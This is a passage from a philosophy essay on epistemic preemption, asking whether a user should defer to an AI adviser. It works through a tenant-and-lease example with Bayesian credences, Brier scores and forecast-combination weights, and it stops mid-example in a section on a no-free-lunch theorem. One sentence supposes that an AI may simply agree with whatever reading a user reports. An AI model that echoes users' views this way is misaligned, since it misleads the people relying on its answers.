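Dormandy herself proposes that someone who believes on authority should base the belief on both the authority's word and any reasons of her own that support it, while reasons against it lose all their force. She thinks a layperson can safely assume that an authority has already considered and rejected the contrary reasons. On her view, if a contrary reason keeps some force, the adviser is a lesser kind of superior and not an authority. Raz held a similar view about action. A law against killing replaces a person's reasons *for* killing, but he can still refrain because killing is wrong.

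This compromise is attractive for action, but it doesn't work for credences. The AI is right 95% of the time, so before the tenant reads the lease herself, her credence in its answer should be 0.95. If reading the lease and agreeing with the AI would raise that credence, then reading it and disagreeing must lower it, because 0.95 is the average of the two resulting credences, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Otherwise she could expect to become more confident just by reading the lease. The table compares three policies in this example.

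| What the user does with her own reading | Credence in the AI's answer when they agree (680 questions) | Credence when they disagree (320 questions) | Average credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never counts it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Counts it only when it agrees | 0.978 | 0.95 | 0.969 |
| Always counts it | 0.978 | 0.891 | 0.95 |

The user who counts her own reading only when it agrees with the AI is overconfident on average. The other two users are not, and the one who always counts her reading can also tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

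Could Dormandy reply that the AI is a true authority for the tenant, so that contrary readings really do have no force? In that case the tenant would have to disagree with the AI just as often when it is right as when it is wrong. But then she would also *agree* with it equally often in both cases, and her agreement would be worthless too. So total-evidence theorists who are impressed by the agreement cases should also let contrary reasons count, even if only a little. (The tenant's verdict doesn't change, since 0.891 is still far above one half.)

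### Giving up a good basis

Even if preemption got every credence right, some philosophers would object to how it changes the basis of a belief. A juror who has ample evidence of guilt but convicts out of prejudice has *propositional justification*, meaning good reasons for the belief, but lacks *doxastic justification*, which requires holding the belief for those reasons.

In one of Dormandy's examples, a botanist leading a hike in the Alps says that some purple flowers are Bavarian gentians. If a hiker had already worked this out from reading she did before the trip, preemption would require her to stop basing her belief on the reading and base it only on the botanist's word. Jäger and Dormandy object that she would detach her belief from a good reason and gain nothing.

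Charity Anderson and Jäger also worry that preemption may be psychologically impossible. On Zagzebski's account, the hiker has to keep her reading in mind and think that it supports her belief, yet not base the belief on it.

Anderson's worry is mainly a problem for Zagzebski's version of preemption, because it concerns reasons that a person still regards as good. People do manage to disregard strong impressions. Grundmann describes someone who knows that she is looking at an illusion and still feels strongly inclined to believe what she sees, but no longer thinks that her impression is a good guide to how things are. On Grundmann's account, the hiker is in a similar position, since the botanist's word has removed the support that her reading gave.

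Keren replies to the charge that preemption does harm by pointing to how people criticize each other. We criticize laypeople who refuse to defer to scientists, and children who won't defer to their parents. But when someone has deferred to an expert, we don't think it appropriate to criticize her for failing to weigh all the available evidence. Keren thinks we would if preempting were a mistake.

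Dormandy answers that we criticize the stubborn layperson for keeping a belief that a recognized authority rejects, whatever the belief is based on. On Dormandy's account, we don't criticize the person who defers because she has probably reached the truth and is justified well enough, though not as well as she could have been. I think Dormandy is right in that Keren's observations fit both views, since a total-evidence theorist would also criticize the stubborn layperson for giving the scientists' word far too little weight.

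A better defense of preemption is that the tenant can't tell whether her basis was good. In a simple model of how she might be right 70% of the time, she reasons well on 40% of questions and gets them right, while on the other 60% her reasoning is worthless and she is right half the time by luck. Out of 1,000 questions, she and the AI agree on 380 where she reasoned well and 300 where she didn't. The AI's agreement therefore raises the chance that her reasoning was good only from 40% to 56%. If she bases her belief on both the clause and the AI's answer whenever she and the AI agree, part of her basis is worthless in 44% of those cases. She may then rely on the same bad reasoning when she reads her next lease.

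This doesn't refute the objection, which concerns people whose reasons are in fact good, but it does weaken the advice one might draw from the objection. The tenant can also treat the fact that she reached the same conclusion as the AI as evidence, and raise her credence to 0.978 without relying on the clause itself. A preemptionist may be able to accept this, since a fairly reliable reader's agreement with the AI is different evidence from the clause she read. The two sides would then agree on her verdict and her credence, and would disagree only about whether her belief should rest partly on the clause.

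### How far the critics go

Lackey opposes preemption most strongly. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she argues that we should never believe preemptively, even if we limit the policy to cases of agreement or cases of disagreement. But she also denies that we should always add an authority's reasons to our own, so it is a little misleading to say that she adds everything up. Always adding would be a bad policy because we could count the same reason twice, as the house buyer does with the crack in the wall.

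Lackey sees experts as advisers. Their word can carry a great deal of weight, but a very confident layperson may sometimes rationally reject it. Her later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, extends her criticism to newer versions of preemption, using cases of experts who abuse laypeople's trust.

Jäger calls Lackey and Hauswald uncompromising and lists himself, Dormandy, Coran Stewart and Sarah Wright as moderates. Wright is hard to place. In *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) she argues that Raz's case for political authority can't be extended to belief, and that preemption suits intellectual vice better than virtue. Yet Lackey describes her as defending a relativized version of Zagzebski's thesis, a version Lackey criticizes.

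Moderates deny that preemption is part of the concept of epistemic authority. Zagzebski thinks that taking someone as an authority means letting her belief replace your reasons. This makes her thesis hard to refute by example, because she can say that people who keep weighing their own reasons aren't treating the other person as an authority. Jäger replies that Zagzebski may define the word as she likes, but that her definition then leaves out an important kind of epistemic authority.

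Moderates usually accept preemption for a completely clueless person with a highly reliable authority, but this is a smaller concession than it seems. On a two-option question, a clueless user agrees with the AI's mistakes as often as with its correct answers, so weighing her own guess leaves her credence in the AI's answer at 0.95. In many cases she has no reasons of her own to replace. The moderates therefore accept preemption exactly where the total-evidence view gives the same result, and the two views disagree only about users who know something.

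Hexsel, who defends a version of preemption, comes close to the same point. On his view, someone is an authority only if she has a substantial number of true beliefs about the subject, and only for laypeople, meaning people with sparse information about it. He thinks most philosophers don't have enough true beliefs about philosophy to qualify, so laypeople shouldn't simply defer to them about it. A tenant who is right about 70% of leases may know too much to count as a layperson, in which case Hexsel's version of preemption doesn't apply to her.

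If the critics are right to reject preemption, does the tenant still have any duty to believe the AI? In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) asks what positive duties we could have toward human experts, given that these duties mustn't break the normal rules of evidence and that some authorities abuse their position.

The normal rules of evidence already require the tenant to change her verdict once she hears the AI's answer. If she remains 70% sure of her own reading, she has made a mistake, because the total evidence supports a credence of 0.89 in the AI's answer. But this is the same kind of requirement as not ignoring a thermometer. Zagzebski describes authority as a power to *create* reasons for other people to believe something preemptively, and nobody has such a power under the rules of evidence. Those rules also don't require her to consult the AI, since they only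 concern the evidence she has. If she ought to ask before she advertises the room, that is because of what she could lose by being wrong.

A duty of this kind also weakens gradually as the evidence does. If the tenant finds out that a landlords' association trained the AI, she should give its "no" less weight and her own reading more. Under preemption, she would first have to decide whether the AI still counts as an authority.

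## Can an AI system be an authority in this sense?

Preemption applies only to authorities, so the tenant needs to know whether an AI can be one before she sets her clause aside. Philosophers wrote most definitions of authority with people in mind, and Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, explains how this excludes machines. Conventionally, an epistemic authority is someone who can inform us by testimony because of her superior knowledge or ability. On most accounts, testifying requires an intention to communicate something, and an intention is a mental state. Deferring to an authority means yielding to her opinion, which is also a mental state. Bell presumes that present AI systems have no genuine mental states, though he grants that nobody can be certain of this. If he is right, the AI has not testified to the tenant, and on this definition it would not be an authority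 even if it were right about every lease.

Other philosophers focus on accountability. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, claim that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

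That seems too strong. If the tenant has compared hundreds of the AI's answers with court rulings and found 95% of them right, she has good evidence for its next answer even if no one is accountable for it. Accountability matters more when she has no such record. A solicitor who can be sued for bad advice has a motive to give good advice, which is some evidence that the advice is right. Once the tenant knows an adviser's success rate, knowing the motive adds little evidence that an answer is true, although she may still want someone to sue if she loses her home.

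### Belief-based and functional accounts

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two kinds of account of authority. Belief-based accounts require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. Functional accounts require only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange adopts Jäger's stronger definition, which also requires an authority to be able and prepared to help the listener. It's debatable whether a machine can be "prepared" to do anything, but an AI that answers whenever the tenant asks gives her the help she would want from a prepared adviser.

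Lange finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject accounts that require authorities to have beliefs. His opponents can instead keep that requirement and reject the intuition, since a charlatan's followers also find it compelling that he is an authority.

Rico Hauswald defends a functional definition of authority in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). On Bell's reading, he begins with the things people actually defer to and finds that some of them have no beliefs or do not testify. He concludes that an authority is anything whose indications of whether a claim is true are strong enough that a person should adopt the attitude they suggest. An AI can meet this definition without believing anything. Hauswald also thinks preemption is never appropriate, so he can call the AI an authority and still say the tenant should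 keep weighing her clause.

Bell objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings strongly indicate its age, so they would be an authority on it, and authority would be nothing more than reliability. A functionalist could reply that an authority has to help with a whole range of questions, while the rings answer only one. But this dispute matters less to the tenant than it might seem. Someone who guesses from a trunk's thickness that a tree is 150 years old, and then carefully counts 212 rings, should drop her guess, and she can see this without deciding whether a tree can be an authority.

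Bell doubts that new definitions help much in general. Another of his examples is Ori Freiman's term "AI-testimony", which covers outputs that convey a proposition, come from a process with no human directly involved, and strike the recipient as human testimony would. Bell imagines a student who has several language models each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in. The professor realises that a machine wrote it, but still learns something from it about Soviet media. It seems that a theory of AI-testimony should cover this case, but Freiman's definition may exclude it because a human chose the essay. Even a good definition would not help anyone decide which of two AI systems to believe when they disagree.

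Bell himself proposes keeping the human words for humans and using a human testifier as a *model* of the AI. He adapts the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of scientific analogies. We can learn about a feature of the AI from the model if the two are alike in the respects that feature depends on and no known difference interferes. For example, a layperson choosing between two human experts can look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Bell thinks the same things matter when she chooses between two AI systems, and that none of the differences he lists between people and machines interferes. He may be too quick to extend this to agreement, because AI systems trained on the same texts may make the same mistakes.

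### Experts, tools and hybrids

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts because expertise requires a relation to understanding that these systems lack. Their argument draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities. According to the summary of the paper in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, AI systems can hold only a weak authority in certain contexts.

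Ferrario and his colleagues think the human and the AI together are a better candidate for authority. They argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, a hybrid agent emerges that can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer would be to this hybrid, not to the AI alone.

This helps the tenant's brother more than it helps the tenant. If he asks her whether the lease allows him to move in, he can treat her and the AI as a single adviser. She can't defer to an adviser that she is part of, and she still has to decide what to believe when she and the AI read the lease differently. Her decision also affects how reliable the pair is. If she overrides the AI on a random fifth of their disagreements, the pair is right 90% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

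In *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (2025), Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that AI should be one of the doctor's tools, under the authority of medical practice, as long as the goal of medicine is to find out why something is so as well as whether it is so. They start from Popowicz's view that a doctor's opinion has authority because a good method of inquiry produced it, so the authority ultimately belongs to medical practice. Medical inquiry involves forming hypotheses, testing them and looking for causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data without needing a theory of what produced them.

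Kerasidou and Kerasidou consider an objection by London, who points out that doctors often don't know why their treatments work either. Lithium stabilises mood, for example, but the reasons are opaque. They reply that medicine tries to close such gaps, partly through randomised trials, rather than simply accepting them. They add, following Alvarado, that accepting something merely because it works may be reasonable on pragmatic grounds but not on epistemic ones.

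This last claim is hard to accept for diagnoses. If an AI's diagnoses have been right 95% of the time, that record is evidence that its next diagnosis is *true*, and so an epistemic reason to believe it, even though the record does not explain the illness. A diagnostic system can also go through the same kind of trial as a drug and may then be approved. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves mention a system for detecting skin cancer that can work autonomously and that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has approved.

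Calling the AI a tool doesn't settle the question of deference either. People often defer to instruments more completely than to experts. A nurse who reads 39.2 degrees on a thermometer doesn't adjust the figure because the patient's forehead felt cool. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, suggest that something can be both an instrument and an expert. On their account, the popular analogy between AI and experts is meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

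### Lange's case against AI preemptionism

Lange accepts that some AI systems may be authorities and asks how users should respond to them. On the view he calls *AI Preemptionism*, the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. Besides the track-record argument, he mentions that some AI systems in narrow fields lack human biases, don't get tired, improve quickly and are free of social and economic pressures. The point about economic pressures is doubtful for a commercial product, since its maker may have an interest in its answers. Lange also notes that language models can change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are reordered.

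He nevertheless rejects AI Preemptionism, because he thinks that three standard objections to preemption are even stronger when the authority is an AI.

A layperson may have a reason that the authority has missed. Lange fears that an AI's success will make users assume it has already taken their reasons into account, and that its opacity will keep them from finding out otherwise. This worry is plausible, but it also applies to people who weigh the AI's answer together with their own reasons. Suppose the tenant thinks the AI is right 99.9% of the time, when it is actually right 95% of the time. If she disagrees with it and weighs its answer together with her own reading, her credence in its answer will be 0.998, when it should be 0.89. Her own reading barely lowers her credence because she has overrated the AI.

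The second objection, from Lackey, is that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities where they have learned to trust the wrong authorities. Lange thinks this is harder to notice with AI, because algorithms can shape what users see without their knowledge and AI systems do not show hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning. The last point fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can express doubt and offer reasons, though these may not be the reasons that produced its answer.

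A tenant who is a preemptionist can still notice that an AI has become unreliable. Suppose an update makes the AI right on only 60% of leases, with errors still independent of hers. She would then disagree with it on 46% of leases, up from 32%. She can treat this increase as evidence about the AI, because whether the AI is reliable is a different question from whether her lease bans subletting. But she has to keep reading leases herself to notice the change, and she may well stop if she never relies on her own readings.

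Lange's remaining objection is that preemption detaches people from their own reasons. A human expert who doesn't explain herself still works within a framework that others share, so they can partly reconstruct her reasoning. A doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis may not know which features of the scan mattered. Lange says the doctor would be abandoning her own basis for the belief without replacing it. But the fact that a system with a certain track record gave this diagnosis is a replacement, and it may support her belief better than her own reasoning did. She still lacks an understanding of the diagnosis, which she may need when the patient asks her to explain it.

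### Lange's four conditions

Lange instead proposes *Total Evidence AI Deference*, the view that the AI's output is a contributory reason, which users combine with their own reasons. Under his rule, someone deciding whether to believe a claim or its negation should defer to the AI unless any of four conditions holds, in which case she should withhold or revisit her deference. The table applies these conditions to the tenant and adds what a preemptionist could say about each.

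| Lange's condition | Example | What a preemptionist could say |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the AI's validated domain | The AI has a good record on apartment leases, but she asks about a farm | The AI is not an authority on farm leases |
| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | She finds that it keeps misreading handwritten changes | She no longer has reason to think that it reads such leases better than she does |
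| A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees | A housing lawyer says that she may sublet | The two authorities cancel out, so she should suspend judgment |
| She has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider | She never showed it her landlord's letter | Preemption does not cover the letter |

A preemptionist can accept all four conditions, which raises the question of whether Lange's rule really is a total-evidence view.

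Suppose that none of the conditions holds. The AI has a good record on apartment leases, no comparable adviser disagrees, and it has read the whole lease, including the "additional occupants" clause. Under the rule, the tenant should defer. Lange's definition of Total Evidence AI Deference implies that the tenant's own reading should still count, which would put her credence in the AI's answer at 0.89. If deferring means giving her reading no weight, her credence should be 0.95. The rule doesn't settle which is right, because it covers only whether to believe the claim or its negation. The difference matters if she is willing to turn away a lodger only when she is at least 90% sure that subletting is forbidden. She should then turn him away at 0.95 but ask her landlord first at 0.89.

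Constantin and Grundmann call their preemptionism limited, claiming only that an authority's belief *typically* defeats a layperson's own reasons. Preemptionists already exempt evidence that the authority seems to have ignored, and Lange's condition about reasons the AI did not consider is nearly the same. Lange does add the practical option of giving the AI the missing reason and asking again, which Bocheński could not do with his flight instructor because the instructor had already taken off.

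Implausible answers are a better test of whether Lange's rule is a total-evidence view. Grundmann argues that preemptionists cannot reject an expert's judgment just because it is outrageous, since some outrageous judgments are true, although he thinks they have other grounds for rejecting some of them. None of Lange's conditions concerns implausibility either. Suppose the AI tells the tenant that her lease obliges her to give the landlord her car. Before asking, she thought the chance of this was one in a thousand. The AI is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If she weighs her prior view together with the AI's answer, she should be only about 2% confident that she owes him the car. Under Lange's rule, she should defer unless she can treat one absurd answer as a sign of recurring errors.

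So the rule as stated is closer to preemption with exceptions. It can be read more charitably as a shortcut for people who can't calculate credences. On that reading, it works well in the running example, where the total-evidence view also recommends the AI's verdict every time, but badly for very improbable claims.

Lange thinks his account helps experts keep their skills and gives an epistemic reason for human oversight, since someone has to watch for the four conditions. But a person can watch for them without weighing her own reasons on every question, and preemptionists also need someone to watch for them.

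He also thinks few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities. They would need sustained accuracy, ongoing checks on their reliability, and ways for users to detect when one of the conditions holds. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they work in a narrow field and have undergone rigorous clinical validation. Higher accuracy alone would not be enough, so an AI that wins a forecasting tournament may still fail to qualify.

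### How much depends on the label

The track-record argument applies whether or not the AI is an authority or has beliefs. Someone who always follows a source that is right on 950 of 1,000 questions will be right on the same 950, whatever the source is.

The defeat argument also requires the authority to have evaluated the evidence better than the layperson. Tree rings don't evaluate anything, but an AI that has processed the whole lease plausibly does something close enough to evaluating it. On this argument, the tenant should adopt the authority's credence, but if the AI has none, she has only its success rate over leases in general to go by.

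Keren's trust argument needs a speaker who invites trust, as Trevor does when he adds "trust me". Bell's method of modelling the AI as a human testifier fails here by its own standard. Sincerity and being a proper object of disappointment or resentment are central to Trevor's invitation, and Bell thinks AI systems lack both.

Perhaps the company that makes the AI is the one inviting trust. That would fit Sparrow et al.'s view that someone has to accept responsibility for a machine's assertions. But the company can at most invite the tenant to trust its product in general, since nobody there has read her lease.

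The tenant may be able to rely on the AI without trusting anyone. On a widespread view in social epistemology, researchers can handle opaque methods only by trusting one another. Inkeri Koskinen argues that neural networks pose a special problem for this view, because there may be nobody who understands everything such a network has learned. *Of Opaque Oracles* argues that relying on an opaque system does not require trust, and offers a counterexample from scientific practice, AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If so, the tenant can rely on the AI without trusting it, and Keren's argument gives her no reason to ignore her clause.

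## How much weight should the weaker judgement get?

If the tenant has no duty to ignore her clause, she can work out how much it should count by applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to the two success rates. She starts with the odds that a claim is true. For each piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

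Let the claim be that she may not sublet, which is the AI's answer. Before anyone reads the lease, the odds are 1:1. The AI answers "no" on 95% of the leases that forbid subletting and on 5% of those that allow it, so its "no" multiplies the odds by 19. She reads "yes" into 30% of the leases that forbid subletting and 70% of those that allow it, so her own "yes" multiplies the odds by 3/7:

1 × (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 8.1.

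Odds of 8.1:1 give a credence of 8.1/9.1, or 0.89, the figure used earlier. If she had agreed with the AI, her credence would be 0.98.

Either way, she should adopt the AI's verdict, so a preemptionist who stays at 0.95 is wrong only about how confident to be. The *Brier score*, a common measure of a credence's accuracy, is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. In the running example, the tenant would score 0.21 on average if she relied only on her own reading, 0.0475 if she always gave the AI's answer a credence of 0.95, and 0.0458 if she weighed both. The preemptionist therefore loses only a little accuracy.

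The loss shrinks as the AI improves.

| AI's success rate | Credence in its answer if the user disagrees | Credence if she agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.891 | 0.978 |
| 99% | 0.977 | 0.996 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.9996 |

In the last row, a preemptionist would be 0.999 confident in both cases, which is close to the values shown. But the user's disagreement more than doubles the chance that the AI is wrong, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 429. The tenant can ignore this when she is deciding about a lodger, but someone checking the dose of a dangerous drug might not want to.

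These figures apply when the AI is equally reliable whichever answer is correct. Suppose it is right on 99% of the leases that forbid subletting and 91% of those that allow it, which averages 95%. Its "no" then multiplies the odds that the lease forbids subletting by only 0.99/0.09, or 11. Before she counts her own reading, the tenant should be 0.92 confident in a "no" but 0.99 confident in a "yes". An adviser's average success rate may therefore not show that one of its answers is much stronger evidence than the other.

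### Several judges

Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so each judge can be given a weight and the weights added. A judge who is right with probability *r* has a weight of log(*r* / (1 − *r*)). With natural logarithms, the AI's weight is 2.94 and the tenant's is 0.85. A judge who is right half the time has a weight of 0. The tenant adds up the weights for each answer. If one answer was more likely to begin with, she also adds the logarithm of its prior odds to its total. She then adopts the answer with the larger total.

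By this rule, the AI's answer counts about three and a half times as much as the tenant's. Suppose two friends, who are also right 70% of the time, read the lease separately and agree with her that she may sublet. Their weights and hers add up to 2.54, which is less than the AI's 2.94, so all three should believe the AI. If a third friend agrees with them, the total rises to 3.39 and all four should believe their own answer, though only with a credence of 0.61.

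The people needn't be unanimous, because opposite votes of equal weight cancel out. Ten such readers who split seven to three against the AI count for as much as four who all disagree with it.

If the tenant overrides the AI whenever she and three friends all disagree with it, she will be right on about 954 questions out of 1,000 instead of 950. All four disagree with the AI on about 20 questions, and the AI is right on about 8 of those and wrong on about 12. That is a small gain for a lot of reading, and she gets it only if the four readers make their mistakes independently of each other and of the AI.

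### Screening off

The idea of screening off, which the defeat argument relies on, has an exact form in probability theory. The AI's answer *a* screens off the tenant's reading *r* from a claim *p* when

Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) = Pr(*p* | *a*).

This is the closest probabilistic analogue of preemption, but it covers only her credence. It leaves out Zagzebski's further requirement about what the belief should be based on.

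Independent errors weaken the case for preemption because they make the tenant's reading informative even when she already has the AI's answer. Her reading adds nothing to the AI's answer only if she shares many of the AI's mistakes. The table shows what happens as the overlap in their mistakes grows, while the AI stays right on 950 of 1,000 questions and the tenant on 700.

| Share of the AI's 50 mistakes that she also makes | AI right when they disagree | AI right when they agree |
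|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 285 of 320 (0.891) | 665 of 680 (0.978) |
| 50% | 275 of 300 (0.917) | 675 of 700 (0.964) |
| 72% | 264 of 278 (0.95) | 686 of 722 (0.95) |
| 90% | 255 of 260 (0.981) | 695 of 740 (0.939) |
| 100% | 250 of 250 (1) | 700 of 750 (0.933) |

Preemption gives exactly the right credence in the middle row. Below that row, the tenant's disagreement should make her *more* confident in the AI, because someone who makes nearly all of the AI's mistakes and many others is almost certainly wrong when she disagrees with it.

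In every row, the AI's verdict is more likely to be right than hers when they disagree. The AI is right on 250 more questions than she is, and they score the same whenever they agree, so it must be right in 250 more of the disagreements, however much their answers overlap. To do better by overriding it, she would need some way to tell one disagreement from another.

The table also supports a modest defense of preemption. The tenant knows the two success rates but probably has no idea what share of the AI's mistakes she would also make. Suppose she thinks any share between 30% and 100% is equally likely. Her credence in the AI's answer should then be 0.94 when they disagree and 0.95 when they agree, so staying at 0.95 either way is a good rule of thumb until she learns something about the overlap.

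### More information or better reasoning

The overlap depends partly on why the AI is more reliable than the tenant. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes a *database expert*, who earns deference by having more information, from an *analyst expert*, who earns it by being better at judging how one thing bears on another. Someone who defers to a database expert could in principle ask for the information and draw her own conclusions. That would be a mistake with an analyst expert, because the analyst is better at drawing conclusions.

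Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds that deferring completely to an adviser means treating her as a *guru*, which is roughly to believe what one expects she would believe if she also had one's extra evidence. For example, an amateur detective who has found a clue that the police missed shouldn't simply adopt the chief inspector's opinion, but should ask himself what she would think if she knew about the clue. This is hard to work out, since the clue may mean something quite different to someone who has seen the whole file. A person with an AI adviser can give it the clue and read its answer.

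Suppose the tenant has typed in all her evidence about the lease, including her landlord's letter. The AI also knows more law than she does, so it is now both a database expert and an analyst. Since she no longer has any evidence about the lease that the AI lacks, Elga's principle seems to tell her to adopt the AI's credence, as a preemptionist would.

That would be right if the AI always drew the conclusion that the documents support. Her own reading would then be a worse attempt at the same inference, and the AI's answer would screen it off. But a 95% success rate can include two kinds of mistakes. Some leases mislead any careful reader, for example because a court has since given a common phrase an unexpected meaning. On others the AI slips and draws a conclusion that the wording doesn't support. Suppose that in 1,000 leases the AI makes 30 mistakes of the misleading kind and 20 slips,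 and that the tenant reaches the conclusion the wording supports 70% of the time. She will make the same mistake as the AI on 21 of the 30 misleading leases and 6 of the 20 slips. When they disagree, the AI will be right 285 times and she will be right 23 times, so her credence in its answer should be 0.925. This is about halfway between the 0.89 for independent errors and the preemptionist's 0.95.

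So giving the AI all her evidence reduces the weight her own reading deserves, but not to zero as long as the AI sometimes makes mistakes. In Elga's terms, her opposite conclusion is extra evidence, and she could type that in too. A good analyst would then give a credence below 0.95, which she could adopt. However, if the AI tends to agree with whatever reading a user reports, its answer will be less informative after she has mentioned hers, so she should get its answer first.

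### Deference and expected accuracy

Jäger quotes a definition from Bokros (2021), on which A is an authority for S on a claim if S judges that A's *expected accuracy* on it is higher than S's would be without A's help. Expected accuracy is how close to the truth someone's credences are likely to be. Bokros asks which response to an authority makes S's credence as accurate as possible, and treats preemption as *complete deference*, in which S adopts the authority's credence whatever her previous credence was.

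Philosophers often model this kind of deference as part of a person's starting credences. Before the tenant consults the AI, she already has a credence of 0.95 in "no subletting" conditional on the AI giving it 0.95, and likewise for every other number. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, argues that this model faces several challenges, especially when the person deferring isn't ideally rational. That seems plausible, since hardly anyone has such a set of conditional credences ready before asking a question.

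Bokros defends complete deference with a version of the track-record argument. Critics had suggested that a layperson could be right more often than the authority by departing from it in selected cases. Bokros replies that she could do so only if she could reliably identify the authority's mistakes. She would then be the better judge of those claims, and the authority wouldn't be an authority on them.

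This reply is correct about verdicts but not about credences. In the running example, the tenant can't identify any of the AI's mistakes, yet weighing both readings improves her Brier score. Her reading can help as long as it isn't redundant, even if she isn't better than the AI at anything.

Bokros would probably say that it *is* redundant. On this account, an authority normally has no reason to become more confident when a layperson reaches the same conclusion from evidence the authority has already used, since that would count the evidence twice. Bokros allows exceptions in which the layperson's agreement shows that the authority hasn't made a slip. These exceptions may well cover most cases for an AI that makes slips on 20 leases in 1,000.

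So far, Bokros has assumed that S is certain of the authority's superiority. People rarely are, and when S is uncertain, Bokros recommends *weighted deference*. S averages the authority's credence and her own, weighting the authority's by how likely she thinks it is that the authority is superior. Since S's own opinion counts unless she is completely certain, Bokros concludes that the total-evidence view is right in the vast majority of cases, though her opinion will often get negligible weight.

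Total-evidence theorists would welcome this conclusion, but averaging isn't a good way to reach it. Suppose the tenant is 90% sure that the AI is the better judge. When she disagrees with it, her own credence in its answer is 0.30, and the average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885, close to the correct 0.89. When she agrees, her own credence is 0.70 and the average is 0.925, which is lower than the 0.95 she would have from the AI's answer alone. The correct figure is 0.98. An average always lies between the two numbers, so agreement can never raise her confidence above the higher one. Bradley concludes more generally, in *Learning from Others*, that averaging opinions and updating by Bayes' theorem are compatible only in trivial circumstances.

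The tenant's case also differs from Bokros's model, in which S's opinion counts because she might be wrong about who the better judge is. The tenant's opinion counts even though she knows who the better judge is.

### Correlated errors in estimates

Averaging works much better for estimates of a quantity. Suppose the tenant wants to know a fair monthly rent for the room. The AI's estimates are typically off by £10 and hers by £30 (these are standard deviations), and neither tends to be too high or too low. What fraction *w* of the way should she move from the AI's estimate toward her own?

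Counting in units of £10, the error sizes are 1 and 3. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − *w*)² × 1 + *w*² × 9 + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × 3ρ.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the smallest error when

*w* = (1 − 3ρ) / (10 − 6ρ).

Economists call this the Bates–Granger weight and use it to combine forecasts. For error sizes *a* and *u*, the general formula is *w* = (*a*² − ρ*au*) / (*a*² + *u*² − 2ρ*au*). The table shows the result if the AI estimates £620 and the tenant £660.

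| Correlation | Weight on her estimate | Combined estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | £624 | £9.50 |
| 1/3 | 0 | £620 | £10 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | £615 | £9.50 |

If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, her estimate should get a tenth of the weight, and including it makes the result about 5% more accurate than the AI's estimate alone. A plain average would typically be off by about £16, much worse than the AI alone.

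When the AI overestimates by £10 and the correlation is 0.6, she overestimates by £18 on average. So if her estimate is above the AI's, both are probably too high, and she should adjust the AI's estimate away from her own, which is why hers gets a negative weight. At a correlation of 1/3, she also overestimates by £10 on average, so the gap between their estimates gives no information about the AI's error, and her estimate is screened off.

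Her estimate adds nothing to the AI's when the correlation between their errors equals the AI's error size divided by hers. If the AI's errors were a tenth the size of hers, a correlation of only 0.1 would be enough. The more accurate the AI is relative to her, the lower the correlation needed. At a still higher correlation, her estimate would be useful again, but with a negative weight.

She needs to know how correlated her errors are with the AI's to choose the right weight. If she believes the correlation is 0.6 and applies the negative weight when the errors are in fact unrelated, her typical error will be about £12, which is worse than if she had copied the AI.

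### The "No Free Lunch" theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that essentially no rule for combining two verdicts on a yes-or-no question is safe whatever the correlation between them.

In their set-up, two or more judges each give a probability that the answer is "yes". Each judge is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that the answer is "yes" in 80% of the cases to which the judge gives 80%. A *collaboration strategy* is a fixed rule that turns these probabilities into a single verdict. They call a strategy *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge in every possible situation, which is a very weak requirement. They call it *non-collaborative* if it always adopts the same judge's verdict, except perhaps when another judge is completely certain. They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

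So majority voting, averaging the probabilities and following the most confident judge can all do worse than the worst judge. This is surprising, because a calibrated judge knows how often she is right at each level of confidence. A small example, built by the method used in the proof, shows what goes wrong. The tenant and the AI read 31 leases, and she follows whichever is more confident.

| Leases | Correct answer | AI | Tenant |
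|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | No | 90% for "no" | Certain of "no" |
| 3 | Yes | 90% for "no" | 75% for "yes" |
| 1 | No | Certain of "no" | 75% for "yes" |

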